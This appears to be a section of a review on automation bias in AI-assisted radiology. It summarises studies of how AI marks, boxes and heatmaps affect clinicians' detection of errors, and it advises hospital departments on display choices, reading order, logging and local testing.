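The experiment in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, July 2026) avoids the problem of comparing two different groups by testing the same readers twice. Ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial program that outlined suspicious areas and scored each one. Cameras tracked their eye movements. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on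 mammography* gives the main figures for the 60 cases.

In 14 of those cases, the program had missed the cancer, and readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. In another 14 cases, the program had put false marks on healthy breasts, and median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers conclude that readers may dismiss false marks, and they advise manufacturers to focus on reducing missed cancers.

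That advice fits the figures, but the rise in specificity doesn't necessarily mean that readers were catching the AI's errors. In one example, a healthy mammogram had three false marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly reported something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. Marks with such low scores may have reassured them. Sensitivity would also fall and specificity rise if readers had simply become less willing to call women back.

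The eye-tracking differences also seem too small to explain a 32-point drop in sensitivity, though they are statistically significant. When the program had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it, as in the second of the 2004 explanations.

### Why missed lesions are harder to catch

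A reader can check a false mark by comparing the small marked area with the surrounding tissue, another image type or an earlier scan. A missed lesion has no mark, so to find it the reader has to search the whole scan as carefully as if there were no software, and on most scans that search finds nothing.

Radiologists who search the unmarked scans also find lesions less often as the software improves. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a new lesion, and the software marks 95 of them along with 270 of the 900 scans without one. Of the 635 unmarked scans, five have a lesion, so a radiologist who searches them all with full attention will find something on one scan in 127 at best. Even a diligent radiologist's attention can drop under those conditions, and Alberdi and colleagues point out that relying on the absence of a warning can even be a sensible use of time. But a radiologist who relies on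 it is no longer an independent check on what the software missed.

The multiple sclerosis study by Combès and colleagues fits this pattern. Its readers rejected nearly all the false marks but added only a minority of the real lesions missing from the mask.

In multiple sclerosis, though, a scan rarely has no marks. A missed new lesion usually sits among marked ones, which is closer to the middle row of the 2004 table. The drop there was smaller, at 13 points, perhaps because the marks kept people looking at the image. But they may look in the wrong places. An eye-tracking study from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands found that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This saves effort when the AI has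 flagged the right area, but any cancer it has missed is in the part radiologists look at less.

### Boxes compared with example images

A larger experiment, published in 2024, compared two ways of explaining an AI's answer. The participants were 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest from internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. For each of eight chest X-rays, they looked at the image and a short patient history, then saw a diagnosis from a simulated AI. Two of the eight diagnoses were wrong.

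The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to one of two displays. One group saw a box around the part of the patient's X-ray that supposedly supported the AI's diagnosis. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the disease the AI had named, with a note that the patient's X-ray resembled it.

| | With a box | With an example image |
|---|---|---|
| Physician correct when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
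| Physician correct when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference in the first row is clear, while the one in the second could easily be chance. Taking both at face value, the better display depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of cases on which it is right, then a physician's overall accuracy is:

with boxes: 92.8p + 23.6(1 − p)

with example images: 85.3p + 26.1(1 − p)

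Boxes are better when 7.5p is greater than 2.5(1 − p), which is when p is above 0.25. Any program a hospital would consider buying is right much more often than one time in four, so on these figures boxes are the better choice.

However, the boxes give only limited protection against the AI's errors. Accepting the AI's answer every time would be right in 100p% of cases, and by the same formula, physicians with boxes do better than that only if p is below about 0.77. If the AI were right 90% of the time, they would be right about 86% of the time, because they would lose more by rejecting correct answers than they gained by rejecting wrong ones. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they aren't, and trainees reading on a website may do worse than specialists at work.

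The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show how many of the physicians who were wrong would have been right on their own. It also had no group that saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation. Gaube and colleagues had made that comparison on chest X-rays in 2023 and found that marked regions helped, at least for physicians who weren't radiologists, but this was when the AI's advice was correct.

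The published counts for each X-ray also let readers separate the errors by type. The AI reported pneumonia on one normal X-ray, called one X-ray with a hiatus hernia normal, and named the wrong disease or injury on the other six.

| Error | Physician correct with a box | With an example image |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia reported on a normal X-ray | 6 of 28 (21%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Hernia reported as normal | 5 of 23 (22%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
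| Wrong finding named (six cases) | 34 of 140 (24%) | 46 of 185 (25%) |

Boxes did about as well as example images except on the false pneumonia, the error a box should make easiest to check. With 28 physicians in each group, that gap may well be due to chance, and it comes from a single X-ray. The table also doesn't show the asymmetry found in the mammogram studies, since few physicians gave the right answer after any kind of error. Physicians who rejected the AI's diagnosis but chose another wrong one were still scored as wrong, so more of them may have noticed a problem than the table shows.

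### Reliance without verification

The same researchers tried to measure whether physicians were checking the advice. Their score combined how closely each final diagnosis matched the AI's with how long the physician had spent on the advice. A physician who adopted the AI's diagnosis after four seconds scored higher than one who adopted it after 40 seconds. They describe a high score as "reliance without verification".

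Physicians shown boxes scored higher than those shown example images, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They also spent less time on the advice, about 19 seconds on average compared with 23. With boxes, they averaged 19.0 seconds on correct advice and 19.6 seconds on wrong advice, so if they noticed something odd about the wrong answers, they didn't spend much longer looking into it.

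Physicians who agree quickly with the AI may still have checked its diagnosis. A box shows them where to look, which shortens the check, so this measure can't distinguish a quick check from a skipped one. The accuracy figures make skipped checks the more likely explanation, though. Physicians should have caught more wrong diagnoses with boxes if the boxes had made checking easier, but they didn't.

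The clinicians also didn't seem aware of the effect. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt, so asking clinicians whether they trust a highlight too much is unlikely to reveal overreliance.

### Does experience protect readers?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, a supposed AI suggested a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks. Twenty-seven radiologists read 40 mammograms, and the suggestion was wrong for 12, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026). Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The very experienced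 group had been practising for more than 15 years on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

A radiologist who ignored the AI would have scored about the same on both sets, assuming the cases were equally hard. Experience helped a good deal, but the experts still made many errors by following the AI. The experiment tested whether a wrong category misleads people and wasn't designed to show whether a marked region would have protected them.

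Marks can also hurt experts more than beginners overall. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis of an older detection program, in which marks raised sensitivity by 1.6 points for the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy breasts and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six who were best. This is compatible with the BI-RADS experiment, which looked separately at wrong suggestions and found that they hurt beginners most, because the older analysis also counted cases in which the program was right. Those cases help weak readers more, since strong readers would have found most of the cancers anyway.

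In another experiment that Roy and colleagues describe, Gaube's team gave clinicians advice written by people and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the clinicians less accurate whichever label it had, so the problem isn't limited to AI. A highlight on a scan may influence clinicians in a similar way to a colleague's note, but one program can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

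### Judging an answer by its heatmap

Heatmaps have a worse record than boxes. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that had done well in the laboratory but badly on hospital images. It was right on only 12 of 21 examinations of arms and hands. The 94 participants were student and qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. For each image, they decided whether it showed an injury or other abnormality, then saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and decided again. After viewing all the images in an examination, they saw the AI's verdict and its confidence.

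| Participants' accuracy | No AI | After the heatmap | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

On average, the heatmap didn't help when the AI was right, and accuracy fell slightly when the AI was wrong. The only significant drop was in examinations that showed an abnormality, where accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap and rose to 72.4% after the AI's verdict. Students changed their minds after 23.5% of heatmaps, compared with 14.3% for qualified staff.

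The design put the heatmap at a disadvantage because participants saw it before the AI's verdict and couldn't know whether the colour marked evidence for or against an abnormality. Many took part on their phones, and their accuracy without AI was only 52%, so the study didn't test skilled readers in a reading room. Having seen every view by then may also partly explain their improvement after the verdict. Still, the results are a fair warning against showing a heatmap without explaining what it represents. The AI's confidence figure wouldn't have helped participants catch its errors either, since it was 99.3% for one of the wrong answers.

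In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) compared eight kinds of explanation, including heatmaps, boxes, written reports and combinations of these. They surveyed 33 people, mostly physicians, with some medical students. Each participant saw one correct and one wrong diagnosis with each kind of explanation. Across all formats, participants trusted half of the wrong diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, and participants found them harder to understand than no explanation.

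Participants liked a box combined with a report best, rating it 4.18 out of 5 for being understandable, but 32% of the diagnoses they made with it were false and another 20% were partly false. The ranking of the formats is uncertain because each came with only one wrong diagnosis, so an unusually difficult X-ray could have made its format look bad. There was still a clear gap between how much participants liked the top-rated format and how well they did with it.

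A written report can sometimes reveal an error that an image wouldn't. One illustration in the paper pairs a diagnosis of atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) with a report that doesn't mention atelectasis and describes a small pneumothorax (air outside the lung). A physician could tell something was wrong without looking at the X-ray, but only because the software's diagnosis and report conflict.

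A highlight can also lead clinicians to reject a correct answer. In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked eight radiologists to assess 300 cases alone and then, more than two weeks later, with an AI. The AI gave them a probability of cancer, likely BI-RADS grades and a heatmap, and they rated whether the heatmap covered the area that mattered to them. On average, the AI raised their sensitivity from 67.9% to 74.0% without lowering specificity. The paper describes four cases in which most of the radiologists kept their own diagnosis despite the AI.

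| AI's answer | Was it right? | Radiologists who thought the heatmap's focus was wrong | Radiologists who kept their own, different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Yes | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Cancer | No | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Benign | No | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Benign | Yes | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

In the first case, seven radiologists had called a cancer benign. The AI was right, but they thought its heatmap highlighted the wrong place, and they kept their answer. In the second case, radiologists also distrusted the heatmap and correctly rejected a false alarm. In the last two cases, everyone thought the heatmap was in a sensible place, and the AI was wrong in one and right in the other. Across these four cases, how plausible the heatmap looked did not indicate whether the AI's answer was correct.

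Four hand-picked cases can't show how often this happens, but they do show how the usual advice, to distrust an answer if the colour is in the wrong place, can fail. As the tests of faithfulness showed, a heatmap may look odd because the network used poor evidence or because the heatmap misrepresents good evidence. A radiologist would have reason to doubt the AI in the first case and the heatmap in the second, but can't tell which case it is.

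The paper is inconsistent about how much the heatmaps mattered. According to its discussion, radiologists changed their risk grades only when they thought the heatmap highlighted a relevant area. But according to the caption for another cancer, all eight radiologists thought the heatmap highlighted the wrong area, yet four junior radiologists switched to the AI's correct diagnosis and three raised their grade. Either the caption is wrong or some radiologists followed the AI without believing its heatmap.

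Clinicians also wrongly override outputs other than heatmaps. Radiologists grading ARIA with software agreed slightly less with the experts than the software alone did, so they probably changed some correct grades to wrong ones.

### Which errors a highlight exposes

The answer depends on the kind of error, and the evidence is much better for some kinds than for others.

| Error | Does the highlight expose it? | Evidence |
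|---|---|---|
| False mark | Often, if the reader has something decisive to compare it with | Good in multiple sclerosis, where few readers accepted false marks; poor results on chest X-rays |
| Missed lesion | No | Lower sensitivity in two mammogram experiments; few missed lesions recovered in multiple sclerosis |
| Wrong outline | Only if the error is large | Indirect, from experts correcting AI outlines of the prostate |
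| Right place, wrong name | The place is visible, but the name needs separate checking | About a quarter of physicians correct after a wrong diagnosis on chest X-rays |
| Right answer for the wrong reason | A heatmap may raise suspicion, but not reliably | Four breast ultrasound cases; developers have found shortcuts this way |
| Faulty measurement behind a mark | No, unless the display includes the measurement's own lines | Tracing errors in epilepsy software |

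The main claim holds up best for false marks, though they are easier to catch in some settings than in others. In multiple sclerosis, tissue that looks the same on last year's scan isn't a new lesion, so comparing the two scans usually shows whether a mark is false. On a chest X-ray, a box around a vague shadow doesn't make the shadow easier to interpret. A suspected cortical malformation in epilepsy is more like the shadow on the chest X-ray.

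Readers may let a visible error in an outline pass, as the oncologists correcting prostate outlines may have done, or they may be unable to see the error at all, as with a thin error around the hippocampus. Researchers do not seem to have put deliberately wrong outlines on brain scans and counted how many of those outlines radiologists fixed.

If software labels the left hippocampus as the right one, anyone who knows the anatomy and the orientation of the image can see the mistake, although again nobody seems to have tested how often they do. A wrong diagnosis can be harder to see. Damage from diseased blood vessels can look like multiple sclerosis, and even a perfectly drawn mask over it confirms only that the damage is there, not what caused it. In the 2024 experiment, physicians often accepted the wrong name for a finding when a box accompanied it.

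Faulty measurements, such as those from tracing errors in epilepsy software, are the hardest of these to spot because the coloured patch accurately displays the incorrect measurement.

### The case for showing the region anyway

Once a hospital has decided to use AI, the alternative to a highlight is a verdict alone, and the highlight has real advantages. A radiologist told only that a scan contains a new lesion has to search the whole brain to check, and may mistake a harmless speck for the lesion. A mask shows the radiologist where to check. It also reveals when the software is right that there is a new lesion but has marked the wrong spot, which a verdict alone can't do.

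The experiments partly support this. In the study by Bernstein and colleagues, when the AI correctly reported a cancer, radiologists were more likely to ask for a CT if they saw a box as well as the verdict. In the 2024 experiment, one of the largest benefits was for a rib fracture, which is small and easy to overlook, like many brain lesions. Of the physicians who saw a box, 64% diagnosed the fracture correctly, compared with 46% of those who saw an example image. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the 12 radiologists in the Dutch eye-tracking study read mammograms from 150 women and detected cancer more accurately with AI support, with no sign that they took longer.

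A display can prevent more mistakes in total by making good advice easier to use than by making bad advice easier to spot. If an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, then at the rates in the 2024 experiment, showing a box instead of an example image would add almost seven correct diagnoses among those 90 cases and lose an average of 0.25 among the other ten.

These results are a good reason to show the region, but most of the benefit comes from readers accepting correct marks. The benefit therefore shrinks as the AI gets worse, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner, which is when radiologists most need to notice errors. A manufacturer can fairly cite these results as evidence that highlights help clinicians find disease, but not that clinicians who see the marks will catch the software's errors. When the software misses a lesion, the evidence suggests that clinicians who see its marks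 are less likely to notice the miss.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether highlighted regions help clinicians catch the AI's errors on brain scans. In a direct test, the same radiologists would read the same scans without AI, with the AI's verdict alone and with a mask, in random order. The researchers would alter some of the masks beforehand by deleting a real lesion or adding a false one.

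## Setting up the display, the reading order and a local test

A department that buys a tool that highlights regions on brain scans may have to decide when the marks appear, what they look like and what happens to the ones radiologists reject. Researchers have tested few of these choices on brain scans, so most of the evidence comes from other images. The department then needs to test its chosen setup on its own readers. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies note that recent studies question whether a radiologist and an AI will catch each other's errors.

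*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment on brain images. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on 20 MRI scans of the brain's blood vessels, and the program had put false marks on ten of the scans. Residents with at most a year in neuroradiology were certain that the falsely marked places were normal in 19 of 30 ratings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without AI. However, the residents found every aneurysm with AI and only 69% without it.

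The study wasn't designed to test missed aneurysms. Many of the readers worried little about them because they assumed the manufacturer had tuned the program to miss very few.

### When the marks appear

The radiologist can see the marks from the start (concurrent reading) or only after reading the scan (second-reader use). *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide, reports that manufacturers have validated most commercial programs for one of these uses, so a department should check which one before choosing. The guide also cites several studies in which concurrent reading was faster but slightly less accurate.

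Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is one form of cognitive forcing, a group of techniques that interrupt quick acceptance of the AI's answer and make the user think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested such techniques on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once, while others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

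| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On the meals the AI got wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers. People chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time with forcing, compared with 64% when the suggestion appeared at once. They still did much worse than people without AI. The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly, so a delay may work as well as having people answer first. People also tended to do worst on the AI's errors with the designs they trusted and liked most, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose a display.

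Tests with radiologists are less encouraging. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers at once, and eight saw them only after entering their own. On findings that experts usually agree about, the results were:

| Radiologists' accuracy | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
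|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

The four-point gain when the AI was wrong is small enough that it could be due to chance. Those who answered first also made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, even though the AI was more accurate than they were, so they missed some useful corrections. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first didn't take longer.

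AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in which human breast radiologists had the opposite problem. Six of them read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suspicion scores by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's score first, they followed the wrong score in 36.1% of the altered cases. When they answered first, they still changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9%. These radiologists may have followed the AI's wrong answers much more often than the veterinary ones because moving a score by one category is a smaller step than reversing a yes-or-no answer.

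Adding Grad-CAM heatmaps roughly halved both rates, to 17.8% and 17.2%, a much better result for heatmaps than in the other experiments. However, the session with heatmaps came last, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

The best argument for reading brain scans unaided first is that it could reduce missed lesions, since marks can't cut short a search the radiologist has already finished. But the first reading must be completely unaided. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that in Germany's breast screening programme, the AI's "normal" tags were visible in the list of waiting examinations, and some radiologists chose their viewing software accordingly. A department that wants an independent first reading should hide such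 tags until the radiologist has entered an answer. It should then ask the radiologist for a decision on every disagreement with the AI, so that correct marks aren't wasted as they were with the veterinary radiologists. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on brain lesions.

The effect on reading time is hard to predict. Kim and colleagues told their readers to look at the marks first, and average time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), AI added about 15 seconds to each of the two readers' median times.

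### How boxes change where readers look

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tracked the eyes of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves and made some wrong. Their main analysis covered only the 96 X-rays on which a box correctly marked a lesion.

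With boxes, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on each X-ray and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. In the Dutch mammography study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers with AI looked at less of the breast. The results may differ because the studies used different kinds of images, but the order of sessions in the X-ray study may also have played a part. The session with boxes came first, when the radiologists were new to the images and the equipment, which could have made them slower and more thorough.

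The restriction to correct marks matters more, because the analysis can't show how people search when the AI is wrong. An appendix gives gaze figures for the other X-rays, but its two sessions appear to be swapped. The paper does report accuracy on them, and the percentages convert to these counts:

| X-rays read correctly (of 12) | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
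| Lesion the AI missed: session with boxes | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Same X-rays: session without boxes | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Healthy lungs with a false box: session with boxes | 11 | 2 | 10 |
| Same X-rays: session without boxes | 12 | 7 | 12 |

Radiologist 2 did far worse with both kinds of error, while the other two radiologists' results changed little. Radiologist 2 was also the fastest, with a median of about five seconds on correctly boxed X-rays, compared with 13 to 15 for the others. Twelve X-rays are too few to measure anyone's reliance on AI precisely, but averaging the three radiologists' results would have hidden the problem, so a local test should report each reader's results separately.

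### Outline, box or filled colour

A filled patch hides the brightness that a radiologist needs to judge. An outline leaves the inside visible only if the lesion is large enough. On one slice, a lesion 3 mm wide might cover a square of nine 1 mm pixels, and a line one pixel thick along its inner edge would hide eight of them. Drawing the line just outside the lesion hides the border with healthy tissue, which radiologists also need to see. A box with a few millimetres of margin avoids both problems, but it doesn't show which voxels the software counted, so radiologists can't use it to spot a wrong volume.

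Researchers don't seem to have compared these shapes on brain scans. Their geometry suggests that a box is better for finding small new lesions and a thin outline is better for checking a measurement. With either shape, the radiologist should be able to hide all the marks with one key while staying on the same slice. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out that an overlay's opacity and position on the screen can change how clinicians respond, whether or not the AI is right.

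A department could also keep the marks hidden until the radiologist asks for them, much like the button in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. This costs little, but busy radiologists may never ask to see the marks. The number of marks also matters. In the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no visible marks to 34 seconds with four or more, according to AuntMinnie.

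### Confidence scores and intermediate results

A confidence score beside each mark could help radiologists decide which marks to check most carefully, but there is little evidence that it does. In the meal experiment, showing one group the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure made no significant difference.

The veterinary study shows how a cut-off can distort the way readers respond to a score. The AI gave every finding a percentage and added a red triangle to those at 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings scored 55% to 59%, but 48% of those scored 60% to 65%. Those who answered before seeing it reported 25% and 40%. This second group rarely changed an answer after seeing the triangles, so most of its increase must have come from the X-rays themselves. The larger increase in the first group suggests that the triangle influenced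 radiologists more than the small difference in scores did.

Before showing confidence scores, a department should check them on its own patients. About 80% of the marks with scores near 80% should turn out to be right. A low score is no reason to hide a mark, since MELD Graph gave a real malformation a score of only 7%. Scores also don't help clinicians find lesions that the system left unmarked. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) argues for showing confidence and making disagreement easy, but reports no experiment.

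Intermediate results are more useful when a mark depends on a measurement. For MELD Graph, these are the traced surfaces, drawn over the T1 scan in the viewer the radiologist already uses. For volumetry, they are the outline of the hippocampus and a description of the reference group, and for multiple sclerosis, last year's scan aligned exactly with the current one. The radiologists who inspected MELD's surfaces nearly always agreed on which were faulty, so people can do this check, but no one has tested whether showing the surfaces leads clinicians to reject more false marks. Few clinicians know how to read the surfaces, so a trained technician could check them first.

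### Rejected marks and the patient's record

In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists ordered slightly fewer needless CT scans when the AI's result would not be kept on file. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said that, because of the possible legal consequences, they would feel compelled to follow up a mark they doubted. Another said a positive AI result unsettles referring doctors, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it.

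Deleting rejected marks would also destroy the evidence when a radiologist wrongly rejects a correct one. A reasonable compromise is to leave rejected marks out of the report and the images that other doctors see, but store them in a separate quality log with the reason for rejection. Local law on medical records may not allow this, so the hospital's lawyers need to approve it. Nobody seems to have tested whether a separate log removes the pressure to follow up.

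### What the rules allow and require

US regulations classify this software by purpose. Triage software moves urgent scans up the reading list but isn't allowed to mark locations on the original image. Detection software may mark suspicious places, but it isn't meant to recommend a diagnosis. Diagnostic software helps to characterise a lesion, for example as suspicious for cancer. A combined category covers programs that both locate and characterise findings. Programs that only measure normal structures generally count as image-processing software.

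A department should read the FDA's clearance letter, which gives the tool's category, before setting up the display. A triage tool may lack an overlay because of its category, even if its network can locate the finding. A scan the tool doesn't flag still needs a full, ordinary reading.

The European Union's AI Act treats many medical AI programs as high-risk. It requires manufacturers to design them so that people can oversee them, including by interpreting the output, overriding it and staying aware of automation bias, a term the Act uses. These duties won't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. The same review notes that the Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision doesn't cover medical devices, so a manufacturer can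 comply without providing a heatmap. The EU's existing medical device rules continue to apply in the meantime.

### Designing a local test

The department should first decide on the software version, threshold, display and reading order it plans to use, because the test results will apply only to that combination.

It then collects cases that the tool gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found theirs by searching radiology reports, which is quick. But a report describes a mark as false only if a radiologist recognised that it was, so the search leaves out the most convincing false marks. Finding lesions that the tool missed takes more work. Two experts can read a run of consecutive scans without the software and agree on the lesions before anyone looks at the marks. Lesions that people noticed only on a later scan are also worth adding, because they are likely to be hard to spot.

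These cases need to go into a reading list with many scans on which the tool was correct. If the tool makes an error on one scan in ten, a list with 30 errors needs 270 scans without one. Few departments can spare that much reading time, and researchers usually accept a less realistic mix. In the aneurysm study, for example, half of the scans had false marks. A high share of errors can make readers unusually suspicious of the software. A high share of disease can change how readily they call a scan abnormal, a concern that *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises about sorted reading lists. The department should match its real rates as closely as it can, withhold the mix from readers and publish it with the result.

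Each reader goes through every scan twice, once with marks and once without. To keep practice from favouring either condition, Kim and colleagues split the scans into two sets. In the first session, the readers read one set with AI and the other without, and at least four weeks later they swapped. Some of the studies described above always used the same order, so a local test that includes this step would be better than them in one respect. The readers should mark where each lesion is, since a yes-or-no answer for the whole scan can be right for the wrong reason.

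The department should count false marks rejected, missed lesions found and correct marks rejected separately. The last count matters because readers who distrust the software can seem careful while rejecting marks that would have helped them. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists giving a second opinion had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a wrong first opinion came from an AI rather than a person. But they also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

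### An example with 30 errors

Suppose one radiologist reads a test set with 15 false marks, 15 missed lesions and 60 correctly marked lesions. The numbers are invented:

| | Total | Right without marks | Right with marks | 95% interval with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False mark (right answer: don't report) | 15 | 15 | 14 | 70% to 99% |
| Missed lesion (right answer: report) | 15 | 13 | 10 | 42% to 85% |
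| All AI errors | 30 | 28 | 24 | 63% to 90% |
| Correctly marked lesion (right answer: report) | 60 | 45 | 57 | 86% to 98% |

With the marks on screen, the radiologist caught 24 of the 30 errors, or 80%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, shows how uncertain that is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.8), n is the number of errors (30), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is (0.864 ± 0.157) / 1.128, so the radiologist's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.90. Narrowing it to about five percentage points either side would take around 250 errors.

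The 80% also combines two very different results. The radiologist rejected nearly every false mark but found only two-thirds of the lesions the AI missed. Without marks, the same radiologist had found 13 of those 15 lesions, so the marks may have done harm there. But the difference could also be due to chance. If four of the lesions were found only without marks and one only with them, a split at least this uneven would occur about 38% of the time even if the marks had no effect.

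The tool could still be worth using. If it correctly marks 90 of every 100 lesions in the clinic, then at these rates the radiologist would find about 76 of the 100 without the tool and 92 with it. The radiologist would miss a few more of the ten unmarked lesions but find many more of the 90 marked ones.

A sample of 30 errors can easily contain no example of a rare failure. If 2% of the tool's errors have a particular cause, such as a confusing surgical scar, there is a 55% chance that none of the 30 will include it. Adding readers doesn't solve this, because ten readers who each see the same 30 errors produce 300 readings of only 30 errors. Treating those readings as independent would make the interval far too narrow. A test lasting a few weeks also can't show whether the radiologist will still be checking as carefully after a year of mostly correct marks.

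### Logging and retesting

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of software that detects blood clots in the lungs, is a useful model for a log. It recorded whether each of 148 radiologists had opened the AI's result, how long they took to respond to an alert and whether they had opened the scan before the alert arrived. It also sorted 53,880 scans by whether the radiologist and the AI agreed, and compared shifts. A department could use the same kinds of data to see whether people on night shifts stop looking at the marks or start agreeing with all of them.

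For brain software, the log should also record:

- the software version, threshold, scanner and type of image
- any processing failure
- each mark the radiologist accepted, changed or rejected, and each lesion added
- the radiologist's first answer, if the department uses unaided reading

Agreement between the radiologist and the software doesn't show who was right, and the log won't include lesions that both missed. To look for these, the department can ask a second radiologist to read a random sample of unmarked scans without seeing the software's output or the first report. If the second radiologist finds no missed lesions in 200 scans, about 1.5% of unmarked scans could still contain one. The department should also add later scans and surgical results to the log.

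The stored test scans need to be run again whenever the software version, threshold or size filter changes. If the marks hardly change, the reading sessions don't need to be repeated. If the marks do change, the readers need a new test, because they may have learned to expect the old errors. They also need a new test if the display or reading order changes, even when the marks stay the same.

Stored scans all come from the old scanners, so they can't show whether the system will fail on a new one, as the retinal system from DeepMind and Moorfields did. The department therefore needs to collect new scans and have experts read them before it relies on the marks. The same applies to a new scanning method, such as a switch from GRE to SWI for finding microbleeds, and to a new group of patients, such as children. With MELD Graph, the department also has to collect at least 20 scans from a new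 scanner to correct the measurements before the test can begin.
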